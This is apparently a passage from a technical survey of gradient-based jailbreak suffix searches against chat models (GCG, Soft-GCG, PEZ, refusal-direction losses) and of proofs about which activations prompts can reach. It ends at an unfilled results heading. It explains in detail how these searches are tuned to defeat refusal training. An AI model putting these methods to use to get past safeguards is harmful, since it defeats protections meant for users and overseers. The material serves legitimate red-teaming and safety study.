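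These errors mostly slow GCG down. With the distance penalty and two changes to how the search samples candidates, Li and colleagues matched GCG's success rate on Llama-2 7B using an eighth of the tests. Their method reached 66.0% in 7 minutes, while GCG reached 65.5% in 49. With the full number of tests, their method reached only 67.2%. These rates come from two judge models that graded the responses for harm, not from phrase matching. If bad ranking were the main reason GCG fails, better ranking with the full number of tests should have raised the success rate more.

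### Soft suffixes and the projection gap

The search would be easier if the suffix didn't have to be made of tokens from the vocabulary. A soft suffix is a list of embedding vectors that an optimiser can adjust freely by following the gradient in small steps. In the toy example, gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches (1, 0), where the loss is zero but there is no token.

The obvious remedy, replacing each optimised vector with the nearest token, can raise the loss. The nearest token to (1, 0) is (0.8, 0.2), which raises the loss from 0 to 0.2. Cakar and colleagues call this kind of increase the projection gap. The nearest token also doesn't always have the lowest loss. A token at (1, 0.25) would be closer to the optimum than (0.8, 0.2) is, but its loss would be 0.25, because this loss function weights errors in $y$ more heavily than errors in $x$. In a real suffix, the vectors at every position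 are replaced at once, and each replacement changes the conditions under which the optimiser chose the others.

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, optimised prompts that make GPT-2 Large classify text, and their results give a sense of the gap's size on ordinary tasks. On film reviews, the model scored 80.8% with a bare template, about 88% with an optimised token prompt and 93.4% with a soft prompt, so the token prompt gained a little under 60% as much as the soft prompt. On news articles, with two training examples for each topic, the scores were 58.3%, 70.9% and 74.9%, and the token prompt gained about three quarters as much. The token search may well have missed better prompts, in which case these figures overstate how much accuracy is lost by using real tokens. They also come from a small model and from tasks that safety training doesn't discourage. Akar compared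 soft and token suffixes in the same way for the task of answering in German.

The token prompts in those experiments came from PEZ, which Wen and colleagues designed to project onto real tokens throughout the search instead of only at the end. PEZ maintains a soft prompt. At every step it finds the real tokens nearest to that prompt, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to update the soft prompt. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes PEZ as a version of projected gradient descent, a standard way of optimising under a constraint.

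PEZ finds the token in the toy example that GCG's shortlist missed. Suppose the soft point starts at (0, 0) and each gradient is multiplied by 0.1. PEZ takes the gradient at the nearest token, which is at (0, 0), and uses it to move the soft point to (0.2, 0). The nearest token is still the same, so the same gradient moves the soft point to (0.4, 0) and then to (0.6, 0). The nearest token is now (0.8, 0.2), which has a loss of 0.2. PEZ reaches it because small steps accumulate in the soft point until a different token is nearest, whereas GCG has to evaluate each jump between tokens in a single step.

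PEZ did badly on jailbreaks, however. Zou and colleagues tested it on the same task of getting a model to produce exact strings, along with GBDA, which optimises a probability distribution over tokens. Neither method succeeded once on Vicuna or Llama-2. On ordinary harmful requests, PEZ succeeded 11% of the time for Vicuna and never for Llama-2, while GCG reached 99% and 56%. Cakar and colleagues also found that PEZ underperformed at jailbreaking. In 2023 it was therefore reasonable to conclude that continuous methods would not work for jailbreaks and that the search had to use real tokens throughout.

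### Soft-GCG

Cakar and colleagues reopened that question with Soft-GCG. For each suffix position it stores a score $\phi_v$ for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into weights:

$$w_v = \frac{e^{\phi_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{\phi_u/\tau}}.$$

The model receives the weighted average of all the token embeddings, so gradient descent can adjust the scores directly. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weight is spread across tokens. If two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, and 0.993 and 0.007 at 0.2. Soft-GCG starts at a high temperature, so that many tokens contribute, and lowers it until one token has almost all the weight at each position. It also adds random noise to the scores to keep the search from settling too early. At the end it takes the token with the highest score at each position.

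Cooling matters because a mixture of tokens can have a low loss even when none of those tokens does alone. In the toy example, two thirds of (0, 0) plus one third of (3, 0) makes (1, 0), which has a loss of zero. If the search stopped there and took the token with the larger weight, it would get (0, 0), where it began. Gradual cooling moves the mixture towards a single token while the scores can still change, so the loss pushes the search towards tokens that work alone.

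Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes to produce a suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat, while GCG took 81 minutes on the same hardware, and Soft-GCG's suffix succeeded more often. Cakar and colleagues had expected to need some GCG steps at the end to close the projection gap, but adding them did not help.

Strings of ordinary tokens that satisfy the objective exist, and Soft-GCG can find one quickly by searching through continuous mixtures of tokens. This suggests that much of GCG's running time comes from its particular way of handling discreteness, which is to test many complete suffixes for every token it changes. Discreteness may still account for much of the difficulty of jailbreaking, because the published scores don't show how much harmful content Soft-GCG gets from the model. Cakar and colleagues scored it by the phrase metric alone, which counts many of this model's replies as successes even without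 an attack, and they produced one suffix for each configuration in the long runs. Soft-GCG may have found a fast way to stop the model using stock refusals without getting much harmful content from it.

Soft-GCG's results are also in tension with those from 2023. Like Soft-GCG, GBDA uses a weighted mixture of tokens with added noise, but Zou and colleagues found that it never succeeded on harmful requests to Llama-2. The cooling schedule may explain the difference, but Soft-GCG's long runs also had four times as many steps, and the scoring differed. An experiment that changed one of these at a time would show which of them matter.

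Soft-GCG worked less well on larger models. In the Gemma 3 family, its phrase scores were 100% on the 270-million-parameter model, 57.7% on the 1-billion, 33.6% on the 4-billion and zero on the 12-billion. The 100% score means little because the smallest model became incoherent, and incoherent text contains no refusal phrases. Cakar and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way. They also warn that Gemma's large vocabulary makes the optimisation harder, since the method stores a score for every token at every position. Vocabulary size might explain why Gemma is harder than Llama, but it can't explain the decline within the Gemma 3 family, where it is the same for every model.

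A short search is a simpler explanation for at least part of the decline. The Gemma runs had 500 steps, although Cakar and colleagues had found that 2,000 gave more consistent results on Llama-2. Li and colleagues, who graded responses for harm, report a success rate of 80.6% on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with plain GCG. That figure is not directly comparable with the 33.6% from the 500-step search, because they optimised a separate suffix for each request, which is easier than finding one that works on many, and took the best of ten each time. Still, 33.6% is clearly not the highest rate that a prompt search can reach on that model, and the zero on the 12-billion model may not be the highest possible there either.

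### Getting stuck

Any search that changes one token at a time can reach a local optimum, a suffix that no single swap improves even though changing several tokens together would. GCG can leave a local optimum because it makes the best swap it tested even when that raises the loss, but its next step may undo the swap. Li and colleagues found that about 6% of GCG's tests repeated a suffix it had already tested. When they made the sampling favour top-ranked candidates without keeping a record of past suffixes, success on Llama-2 fell from plain GCG's 58.2% to 42.2% with the same number of tests, probably because the search kept returning to the same suffixes.

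Jailbreak experiments are poorly suited to measuring how often this happens, because a failure might come from the search or from the target phrase. The feature task that Cardoso and colleagues used avoids this ambiguity. The search tries to activate a feature as strongly as possible, and its success is measured by that same activation, so a weak result can only mean that the search did badly or that no short text does better. As an independent benchmark, they also had passages from a large text collection that were known to activate each feature strongly.

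GCG often stopped short of that benchmark, especially for features in later layers. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it three times from the same starting prompt, the best and worst results typically differed by 20% of the strongest activation found in the text collection, because GCG samples token swaps at random. Starting from a prompt written by the model itself led to a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. A search that uses no gradient, and instead builds a prompt by appending likely next tokens and keeping the best few versions, beat GCG on 43.6% of the features. ADAPT, the method Cardoso and colleagues propose, combines the two approaches and maintains several groups of prompts that don't compete with each other. It beat GCG on 70.4% of 486 features.

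These runs lasted only about 80 seconds, and the benchmark passages may have been longer than the ten or so tokens available to GCG. Even so, the spread in results between identical starts shows that individual runs missed better prompts in many cases. A single failed GCG run is therefore weak evidence that no suffix works.

In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for a jailbreak suffix that would work on many requests at once. Instead of one long GCG run, they made several short ones, continued the most promising, and chose the final suffix from all the candidates produced. The total number of steps, the model, the suffix length and the local search stayed the same. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, success on 200 HarmBench requests rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, averaged over three repetitions and judged by the HarmBench classifier.

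Restarts explain only part of the improvement. GCG selects suffixes by their average loss over the training requests. Xiao and colleagues replaced that rule with one that also counts how many requests have a low loss and gives extra weight to the hardest ones. With short runs and the old rule for choosing the final suffix, success was 55.0%. Using the new rule for that choice too raised it to 78.7%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from a better final choice, and the rest from broader search and a better choice of which runs to continue. On another GCG variant, most of the gain appeared before the final choice. In both cases, a search can find a good suffix and then discard it because a worse one has a lower average loss.

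### When a lower loss does not mean a better suffix

In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked at this mismatch directly. They ran GCG for 500 steps, sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps, and measured the loss and success rate of each. The most successful suffix overall did not have the lowest loss. Neither did the most successful suffix in the final batch, whether they measured success with a phrase metric or the HarmBench classifier.

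One explanation for GCG's failures is that it averages the loss over all the tokens of the target phrase, although the first token largely decides how the reply will go. For example, with a ten-token target, suffix A might give the first token, "Sure", a probability of only 5% and each later token 98%, given the tokens before it. Suffix B might give every token 70%. The average losses are about 0.32 for A and 0.36 for B, so GCG ranks A higher. But a model that picks its most likely token will open with "Sure" under B, while under A it will almost certainly open with something else, such as "I'm sorry", and the 98% probabilities apply only if the reply starts with "Sure".

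The scatter plots from Zhou and colleagues show the mismatch but do not isolate its cause, and there are other possible causes. The model may produce the whole target phrase and then refuse, or it may open as requested and then do something harmless, such as naming a dangerous function but implementing it safely. Xu and colleagues describe both kinds of reply. Long optimisation can also fit a suffix too closely to the models used in the search. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four open models and tested it on others. Success on the other models rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, although the loss on the original four did not get worse.

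A prompt can also succeed with a high loss. Li and colleagues tested GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. AutoDAN's loss was nearly twelve times GCG's (5.74 against 0.485), yet it succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 80.6% for GCG. Its prompts got the model to help without making it likely to open with the target phrase. Xiao and colleagues note a related inefficiency in searches for one suffix that works on many requests. The loss on a request rarely reaches zero, even after the suffix works on it, so the search keeps trying to lower that loss when the effort could go to harder requests.

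A suffix search can appear to be making progress because its loss is falling, even when it never succeeds. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence against this kind of attack under which extending the search from 1,000 to 4,000 steps gradually lowered the average loss but left the success rate at zero.

Several groups have therefore changed the objective. Zhou and colleagues give more weight to the first few tokens and add a term that makes refusal phrases less likely. Xu and colleagues first penalise refusals that follow the target phrase, then penalise harmless continuations. They report a 100% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, against 54% for GCG. Li and colleagues tested the same method with their own judges and gave every attack the same, smaller number of steps, and the advantage shrank to 68.9% against 58.2%. On Qwen3.5-4B, the method reached a lower loss than GCG but succeeded less often,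 at 74.5% against 77.9%. How much the new objective contributed is unclear, because Li and colleagues were promoting a competing method and Xu and colleagues had changed the candidate ranking as well as the loss.

All these objectives still score the text of the reply, unlike the searches that Cakar and colleagues aimed at the refusal direction.

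## Which internal states a prompt can produce

A token search can also target the model's activations instead of its reply. This works only if some prompt produces those activations, or activations close enough to have the same effect. Mishra and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no prompt exactly produces a steered activation, but other experiments show that short prompts can give considerable control over what a model writes.

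### Prompt-reachable activations

Take one layer of a fixed model. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the vocabulary and $K$ the greatest number of tokens the model accepts, so that $\mathcal{V}^{\le K}$ is the set of all possible prompts. If $r_k(s)$ is the activation at position $k$ when the model reads prompt $s$, the prompt-reachable activations at that layer are

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, r_k(s) : s \in \mathcal{V}^{\le K},\ 1 \le k \le |s| \,\}.$$

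Suppose a toy model has three tokens and each activation is a pair of numbers. The three one-token prompts produce the activations (2, 1), (0, 3) and (−1, 1). Two-token prompts add at most nine more points, one for each ordered pair of tokens. Longer prompts add many more, but the number of points is always finite, so they never fill any area of the plane.

The number of activations a prompt can produce depends on the token position. Causal attention lets only the first token affect the first position, so the number of possible activations there is at most the size of the vocabulary. This maximum grows by a factor of the vocabulary size with each later position. Chat users can produce fewer activations than someone who chooses every token, because the chat template fixes the tokens around their message.

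### Why steering misses the reachable set

Mishra and colleagues define steering as adding a vector $v$ at every position, where the model computes each activation from the steered ones before it:

$$\tilde{r}_i = F(\tilde{r}_{<i}, s_i) + \lambda v.$$

Here $F$ is the model's own computation up to the chosen layer, $s_i$ is the current token and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

The simplest theorem is about random steering vectors. In the toy model, steering takes (2, 1) to another reachable point only if the added vector is exactly (−2, 2) or (−3, 0). A vector drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of matching either of these, or any vector on a finite list. The steered activation is therefore almost surely unreachable, in the mathematical sense that exceptions exist but have zero probability of occurring.

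The refusal direction is computed from the same model's activations, so it isn't random. If the harmful and harmless sets each contained one prompt, the direction would be the difference between two reachable activations, and adding it to one would give exactly the other. A second theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each set. The difference between the two sets' averages then seems unlikely to equal the difference between two particular activations, but this needs a proof because both differences depend on the same weights.

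The proof treats the model's weights as variables. Suppose a toy model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and gives the activation $ab$ on one prompt and $a+b$ on another. The activations are equal when $ab = a+b$, for example at $a = b = 2$. The solutions form curves in the plane of possible weights. Curves have no area, so randomly chosen weights have zero probability of making the two activations equal.

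Real-analytic functions all behave this way. These are functions that equal their Taylor series near every point, and they include the usual components of a transformer. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues apply this to the squared distance between the steered activation and another prompt's activation,

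$$g(\Theta) = \lVert r'_k(\Theta) - \big(F(\tilde{r}_{<i}, s_i; \Theta) + v(\Theta)\big) \rVert^2,$$

where $\Theta$ stands for all the weights and $r'_k$ is the other prompt's activation. To show that $g$ isn't zero everywhere, they need only one setting of the weights at which it is positive. In the toy model $a = b = 1$ will do, since $ab$ is then 1 and $a+b$ is 2. For a transformer they set most weights to zero and choose embeddings that make the two activations easy to compare. If the prompts differ only at an earlier token, they add an attention head that carries information about that token forward. The argument handles one pair of prompts at a time, but there are finitely many pairs, and finitely many zero probabilities add up to zero.

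Trained weights are not random draws either, so Mishra and colleagues rely on a proof from Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025). *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token, a property called injectivity. This holds for randomly initialised weights, and training preserves it because a step of gradient descent is a real-analytic map. Except on a set of measure zero, that map can stretch or bend a region of weight space but cannot collapse it to zero volume. The model therefore remains injective with probability one after any finite number of steps.

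Nikolaou and colleagues also tested injectivity in practice. They compared 100,000 prompts in about 5 billion pairs and found no two with the same last-token activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two activations was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last, far above the 0.000001 threshold for counting them as the same. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and again found no matching activations.

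An adversary could still choose a steering vector to match a particular prompt's activation, such as (−2, 2) in the toy example. But Mishra and colleagues show that the steered and natural activations would almost surely differ at the next position, where the same vector would have to close a different gap. A prompt could match steering throughout a reply only if this coincidence recurred at every token.

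The theorem on difference-of-means vectors also assumes that the prompts used to compute the vector vary in length, and that no position has the same token in every prompt of a set. Mishra and colleagues consider both assumptions realistic, but chat templates violate the second if it is taken literally, because they put identical tokens at the start and end of every prompt. The proof can probably be repaired, since it seems to fail only when all the harmful prompts share one token at a position where all the harmless ones share a different token. Templates don't create this mismatch because they give both sets the same tokens.

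The theorems cover adding a fixed vector but not directional ablation. A similar argument should work for ablation, which sets the activation's component along the refusal direction to exactly zero. An unedited activation would have a zero component there only by coincidence, but a full proof would have to show this for every layer where the edit acts.

### Trying to turn steered activations back into text

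Injectivity means that an activation identifies the prompt that produced it. Nikolaou and colleagues used this to build SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations at every position of one layer. It tries tokens at the first position until one gives the observed activation, fixes that token, and moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, in 28 seconds on average. The soft-prompt method PEZ recovered none of them in over 100 minutes, which is another case of a general token search missing a prompt known to exist.

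Mishra and colleagues tested SipIt, a method for recovering a prompt from its activations, on steered activations in the chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They subtracted the refusal vector on ten harmful requests and, on ten general questions, added a vector that makes the model answer in an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the prompts from the unsteered activations, but when the activations were steered, it found no match for even the first token of any prompt in any model.

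The failure at the first token is conclusive, because only the token itself affects that position, so SipIt can check every possibility. But it isn't very informative, because a prompt could fail to imitate steering at its first token and still have the same effect on the reply.

Mishra and colleagues then took the closest token at each position, even though none matched exactly. These tokens usually reproduced the original prompt and otherwise came close, even at high steering strengths. When the model read the reconstructed prompts without steering, it replied as it normally would.

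The search probably returns the original prompt because its activations are still the closest to the steered ones. For example, suppose a token's natural activation is (2, 1) and steering adds (0, 3), giving (2, 4). Two other tokens would have given (5, 1) and (−1, 2) at the same position. These are about 4.2 and 3.6 away from the steered activation, while the original is 3 away. Another token would be closer only if its activation differed from the original's largely in the direction of the steering vector, and few tokens in the tests met that condition.

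Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering causes shifts in activations that no prompt can reproduce. The SipIt test supports only the narrower claim that a prompt of the same length, built one token at a time, doesn't come close to reproducing them. The test doesn't cover longer prompts whose tokens work together.

### Prompts that stop refusal by another route

To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues used many-example jailbreaking, in which the prompt shows the model a series of harmful requests with compliant answers before the real request. They took the answers from the steered model and varied the number of examples from 1 to 64. After the examples, they placed the test request and the steered model's reply, then compared the activations on this request and reply with those under steering.

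The prompt with no examples produced the activations closest to the steered ones, and adding examples increased the distance. In Llama, 32 or 64 examples still bypassed refusal, so the prompt and the steering vector had similar effects on refusal but produced different activations.

The evidence is weaker than that summary suggests. Mishra and colleagues measured success with a phrase metric on ten requests. In one of their samples, the model turned the request into a harmless one after 64 examples, which a phrase metric counts as a success. The pattern was also less clear in the other models, where the distance grew only slightly and success followed different trends.

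Total distance is also a poor measure of whether a prompt has done what steering does. Suppose steering moves an activation from (2, 1, 0) to (0.8, −0.6, 0), and the third number tracks the length of the conversation. A long prompt might produce (0.8, −0.6, 5), which changes the first two numbers exactly as steering does. But this activation is 5 away from the steered one, while the original is only 2 away. Sixty-four examples change much besides refusal, so measuring the component along the refusal vector separately would show whether the examples had lowered it.

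Mishra and colleagues made preliminary attempts with other methods, including GEPA, in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt based on its results. For Llama-3.1-8B, GEPA produced a prompt that told the model to comply and quoted the start of the steered reply, but the model still refused in the published sample. They also showed Llama-3.2-1B a complete steered reply and told it to copy the text. It copied the text word for word, but its activations on the copied text still differed from the steered ones.

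### Exact equality is not equal behaviour

The copying test shows that a prompt can produce the same text as steering without producing the same activations. Copying is of little use as a jailbreak because the prompt already contains the answer, but the result conflicts with a caption in the same paper that says "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". The theorems are about activations, not replies. According to the paper's discussion, some jailbreaks may succeed without resembling steering. The paper also reports a one-word attack that came close to steering's phrase score on most of the models tested.

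Even if no prompt can exactly reproduce an internal state, a prompt may still produce the same behaviour. Suppose two people ask a model for a pancake recipe, one ending the request with a full stop and one without. Because of injectivity, the two prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token, but the replies may be identical.

A set can also miss almost every point in a space and still have members close to all of them. For example, a random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Because the number of prompts is finite, the activations they produce can't come arbitrarily close to every activation, but the theorems give no minimum distance. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate closeness to future work, and Akar addresses it directly with suffix searches.

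The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real computers store activations with limited precision, and rounding is not a real-analytic operation. Suppose a model stores 4,096 numbers per activation at 16 bits each. One activation can take at most 2<sup>65,536</sup> values. A token from a vocabulary of 256,000 carries about 18 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,700 tokens than there are values, and some of those prompts must share an activation at a given layer and position. This doesn't show that a prompt can produce a steered activation, but it means the proof doesn't rule that out for long prompts on real hardware. In practice, coarser rounding didn't change the results. Mishra and colleagues repeated their tests on a version of Llama with 4-bit weights and again found no match, and Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights.

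### What a suffix cannot change

A suffix also cannot change activations at earlier positions, because attention is causal. Suppose a request has 50 tokens, the suffix has 20, and the closing part of the template has 5. Steering at every position changes the activations at all 75, while the suffix can affect only the last 25. The activations at the first 50 are the same with or without the suffix, so no suffix can even approximate steering there.

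This could matter for refusal because Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of a request mainly reflect whether the request is harmful. A suffix comes after that token, so it can change only how later positions use this information, for example by drawing their attention elsewhere. Editing the activations can remove the information where it first appears.

*Steer Like the LLM* points out that a steering prompt placed before the request changes the activations at all the original prompt's tokens as well as those of the reply. It describes any such prompt as an edit to activations, equal to the difference between the activations with the prompt and without it. This edit varies with the prompt and with each token of the reply. Most edits to activations, however, don't correspond to any prompt.

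A suffix search can avoid the problem by comparing activations only at positions after the suffix, as Akar's search did at the template tokens. The suffix can at least influence those activations, but they leave out much of what steering changes.

### Counting conditions

A rough count, not taken from any of the papers, shows how much harder it is to match whole activations than one component. Suppose a model has 32 layers, five template tokens after the request and 4,096 numbers per activation, as Llama-3 8B does. Suppose also that a match only requires each number to fall in the correct half of its range. If half of all suffixes meet each condition, and the conditions are independent, each added condition halves the number of suffixes that remain.

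A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows roughly 2<sup>360</sup> different 20-token suffixes. If each condition a suffix must meet halves the number that remain, about $2^{360-n}$ should remain after $n$ conditions.

| What the suffix must match | Conditions | Suffixes expected to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal component at one layer and one position | 1 | 2<sup>359</sup> |
| Refusal component at all layers and five template tokens | 160 | 2<sup>200</sup> |
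| Whole activation at one layer and one position | 4,096 | none |
| Whole activations at all layers and five template tokens | 655,360 | none |

By this count, lowering a single projection is easy, and a vast number of suffixes would lower it even throughout the template. Matching one complete activation, however, takes more than ten times the information that the suffix carries. Greater precision would require still more information. If each number had to fall in the correct sixteenth of its range, which takes four bits, even the 160 refusal components would need 640 bits.

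The count probably overstates the difficulty, because the conditions are far from independent. The residual stream is a running sum, so activations at neighbouring layers are similar, and a suffix that lowers the refusal component at one layer will often lower it at the next. Steering also starts from an activation the model produced itself, and may barely change many of its 4,096 numbers.

Longer prompts also carry more information. About 230 tokens would provide 4,096 bits, and about 36,000 tokens, which many current models can accept, would provide 655,360. That is only enough for a rough match, and it doesn't guarantee that some arrangement of tokens produces the required activations. But the bit count doesn't rule out near matches for long prompts the way it appears to for short suffixes.

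It also doesn't explain why prompt searches fail to stop refusal. The table gives the number of suffixes that reproduce one particular activation, but a prompt can stop refusal by producing any of the many activations that lead the model to answer.

### Continuous inputs reach much further

A prompt can't produce steered activations because it must consist of real tokens, not because of the model's layers. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that GPT-style transformers are almost always surjective when their inputs can be any vectors. A function is surjective if every possible output comes from some input.

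Most current models normalise a vector before a layer processes it, which keeps what the layer adds to the residual stream within fixed limits. As a result, every possible output vector comes from some input vector. Suppose a layer receives one number $x$ and adds something between −1 and 1. At $x = 10$ the output is at least 9, and at $x = -10$ it is at most −9. The output changes continuously with $x$, so it takes every value in between. Wider ranges of $x$ give wider ranges of output, so every number is the output for some $x$. Jiang and Haghtalab use topology to extend this reasoning to vectors. Attention and MLPs don't generally have this property on their own, but they gain it when the model normalises their input and adds their output to the residual stream.

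This result is compatible with the one on steering because the two allow different inputs. Freely chosen input embeddings can in principle produce a steered activation, but embeddings of tokens from the vocabulary almost surely can't. Since the required vectors need not correspond to tokens, the theorem doesn't show that typed prompts can jailbreak every model. Jiang and Haghtalab present surjectivity as evidence that every model can in principle be jailbroken, but they also note that an input may exist and still be impossible to find in a reasonable time.

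Even when a search finds such an input, it may look nothing like text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are invertible only when the inputs are restricted to real text. Without that restriction, different input vectors can produce the same output, so a continuous search can closely match the output using vectors that are far from any prompt that would have produced it.

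Continuous inputs can also hold a lot of information in practice. According to *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), one trained input vector can make a model reproduce a text of up to 1,568 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B can store 7,168 tokens in 16 vectors. This casts doubt on one of the tests by Mishra and colleagues, who optimised between 1 and 15 soft tokens in front of a request to the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B and couldn't reproduce the steered reply. Their theorem doesn't cover soft tokens, and a lack of capacity seems an unlikely explanation, so the optimisation may have failed.

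### How much text each kind of control can fix

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) compares continuous and token inputs by using each to try to make a model produce an exact string of random tokens. For the activation attack, Fort optimised a vector to add to the embeddings of the first few tokens. For the token attack, he went through the same positions in order, tried every token in the vocabulary at each, and kept the best.

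On Pythia-70M, a small model without chat training, controlling the activations at one position determined about 24 output tokens half the time. An attack on the input tokens needed about 12 of them to determine one output token, 17 to determine two and 33 to determine four, which averages to about eight input tokens per output token. Per input position, editing activations therefore gave about 200 times as much control over the output.

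Most of this advantage comes from having more options. Each Pythia-70M activation has 512 numbers stored at 16 bits, or 8,192 bits, while a choice among about 50,000 tokens carries only about 16 bits. Each bit of token input had more effect, however. Fort calculated that an attacker had to control 21.7 bits of activation for each bit of output, but only 8.3 bits of tokens. He attributes this to training, which uses tokens and never arbitrary vectors.

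Prompts can probably do more than the token figures suggest, since Fort's search went through each position only once, while GCG can change the same position repeatedly. Even at Fort's rate, a 20-token suffix could control about two tokens of the reply, enough for a short agreeable opening. This is a rough extrapolation, because Pythia-70M has no refusal training for the attack to overcome. But it suggests that a 20-token suffix has enough capacity to affect refusal, though far too little to specify an activation.

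Distance from the reply was not a serious obstacle either. Placing up to 100 random tokens between the edited activations and the output made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens, editing one position still determined about eight output tokens. The few template tokens between a suffix and the reply are therefore unlikely to weaken the suffix's influence just by adding distance, although chat training may give them a role that random tokens don't have.

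Some users can supply continuous inputs without access to the model's internals. Fort notes that models that accept images often convert them into vectors and insert these among the text embeddings. These vectors need not match any token's embedding, so an image may produce activations that no typed prompt can. The theorems about steered activations apply only to text.

### Reachable replies

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of reachability from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. An output is reachable from a given text if some prompt placed before that text makes the model produce it, regardless of the activations along the way. This definition is closer to what a jailbreaker needs than the one based on activations.

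"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" tested how often a short prompt can make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. The tests used Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B, none of which had chat training. For each of 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia, the paper searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make the model predict the token that actually followed. It used GCG for prompts of four tokens or more. The search succeeded over 97% of the time in every model. When the target was instead one of the 75 tokens the model had ranked as most likely, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time.

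The rate fell to 46.4% on Falcon-7B for targets drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Among the targets that the searches reached, those the model had ranked as least likely did not need longer prompts than the others. Adding four tokens or fewer made some of these very unlikely tokens the most likely. A low probability before the search is therefore weak evidence that a token is unreachable. All these rates are lower bounds, since the searches may have missed prompts that work.

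Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what a prompt can do within a single attention layer. The layer's output at a position combines a contribution from the fixed text with one from the prompt. To produce a given target output, the prompt must cancel any part of the fixed text's contribution that points away from the target. This is impossible if that part, measured with the fixed text alone, is larger than $k\gamma$, where $k$ is the number of prompt tokens and $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights and the sizes of the embeddings. If $\gamma$ were 0.5 and the part to cancel had length 3, no prompt of five tokens or fewer could succeed. The bound grows with $k$, so it restricts longer prompts less.

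The limit applies to one layer's output vector, not to a whole model's behaviour, and $\gamma$ may be large enough in practice that the limit rules out very little. But the mechanism behind it could still make some activations hard for a short prompt to produce, because the request's own tokens keep contributing to the attention output and the added tokens have to outweigh them.

The earlier paper *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) treats a meaning as a class of sentences that a model or a human judge regards as equivalent. Under its assumptions, a well-trained model can reach any meaning from some prompt, though possibly with small probability. The same idea applies to refusal, where the target is the whole class of activations that lead to a harmful answer. The proof that steered activations are unreachable covers only particular members of that class.

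These results don't show that a prompt can make a chat model give harmful answers. Bhargava and colleagues forced a single token in models that had never learned to refuse, and they placed the prompt before the text, where it could affect every later activation. A jailbreak suffix comes after the request and has to keep the model answering for hundreds of tokens, which is harder than making "Sure" the most likely first token.

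## Searching for suffixes that suppress the refusal direction

GCG searches for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening likely, whatever internal change that takes. If one direction controls refusal, a search could instead look for a suffix that suppresses that direction, ignoring the wording of the reply. Cakar and colleagues thought this might expose more fundamental weaknesses, because it targets the mechanism of refusal rather than a symptom of it in the reply's opening. They also thought the suffix might work better on new requests than one fitted to particular target phrases, because the direction is derived from many different requests.

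### A loss on the projection

The search itself can stay the same as in GCG, and only the loss changes. If $a_i^{(l)}(x,s)$ is the activation at layer $l$ and position $i$ when the model reads request $x$ with suffix $s$, the new loss is the average squared projection onto the refusal direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_A(s) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{(l,i)\in A} \big(\hat{r}\cdot a_i^{(l)}(x,s)\big)^2.$$

Here $A$ is the set of layers and positions where the experimenter measures the projection. A loss of zero means the activations at all those places have no component along $\hat{r}$. Directional ablation imposes the same condition on every activation in the model.

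Cakar and colleagues tried five versions of the loss. Single measures the projection at one layer and at the last position before the reply, where the refusal direction came from. Layer measures it at the same layer for every position in the prompt, Token at the same position for every layer, and All at every layer and position. Negative uses the same layer and position as Single but doesn't square the projection, so the search can keep lowering the loss by pushing the projection below zero.

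Suppose a toy model has two layers and two positions. The projections onto the refusal direction are 1 and 2 in the first layer, and 1 and 3 in the second. The Single loss, taken at the last position of the second layer, is 9, and the All loss is (1 + 4 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3.75. If a suffix lowers the 3 to 0 and changes nothing else, the Single loss falls to zero, so a search using it has nothing left to reduce. The All loss is still 1.5, so a search using All would continue.

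Because of causal attention, a suffix cannot change activations at the positions before it. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, point out that a loss of this kind should measure only positions from the first adversarial token onwards. The broader versions, Layer and All, also include the request's positions, which only add a constant to the loss. With a 20-token suffix and five template tokens, most of the positions the search can affect are in the suffix, so it can lower the average considerably by choosing suffix tokens that have little refusal component of their own, even if the template tokens just before the reply hardly change.

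### Results on Llama-2-7B-Chat

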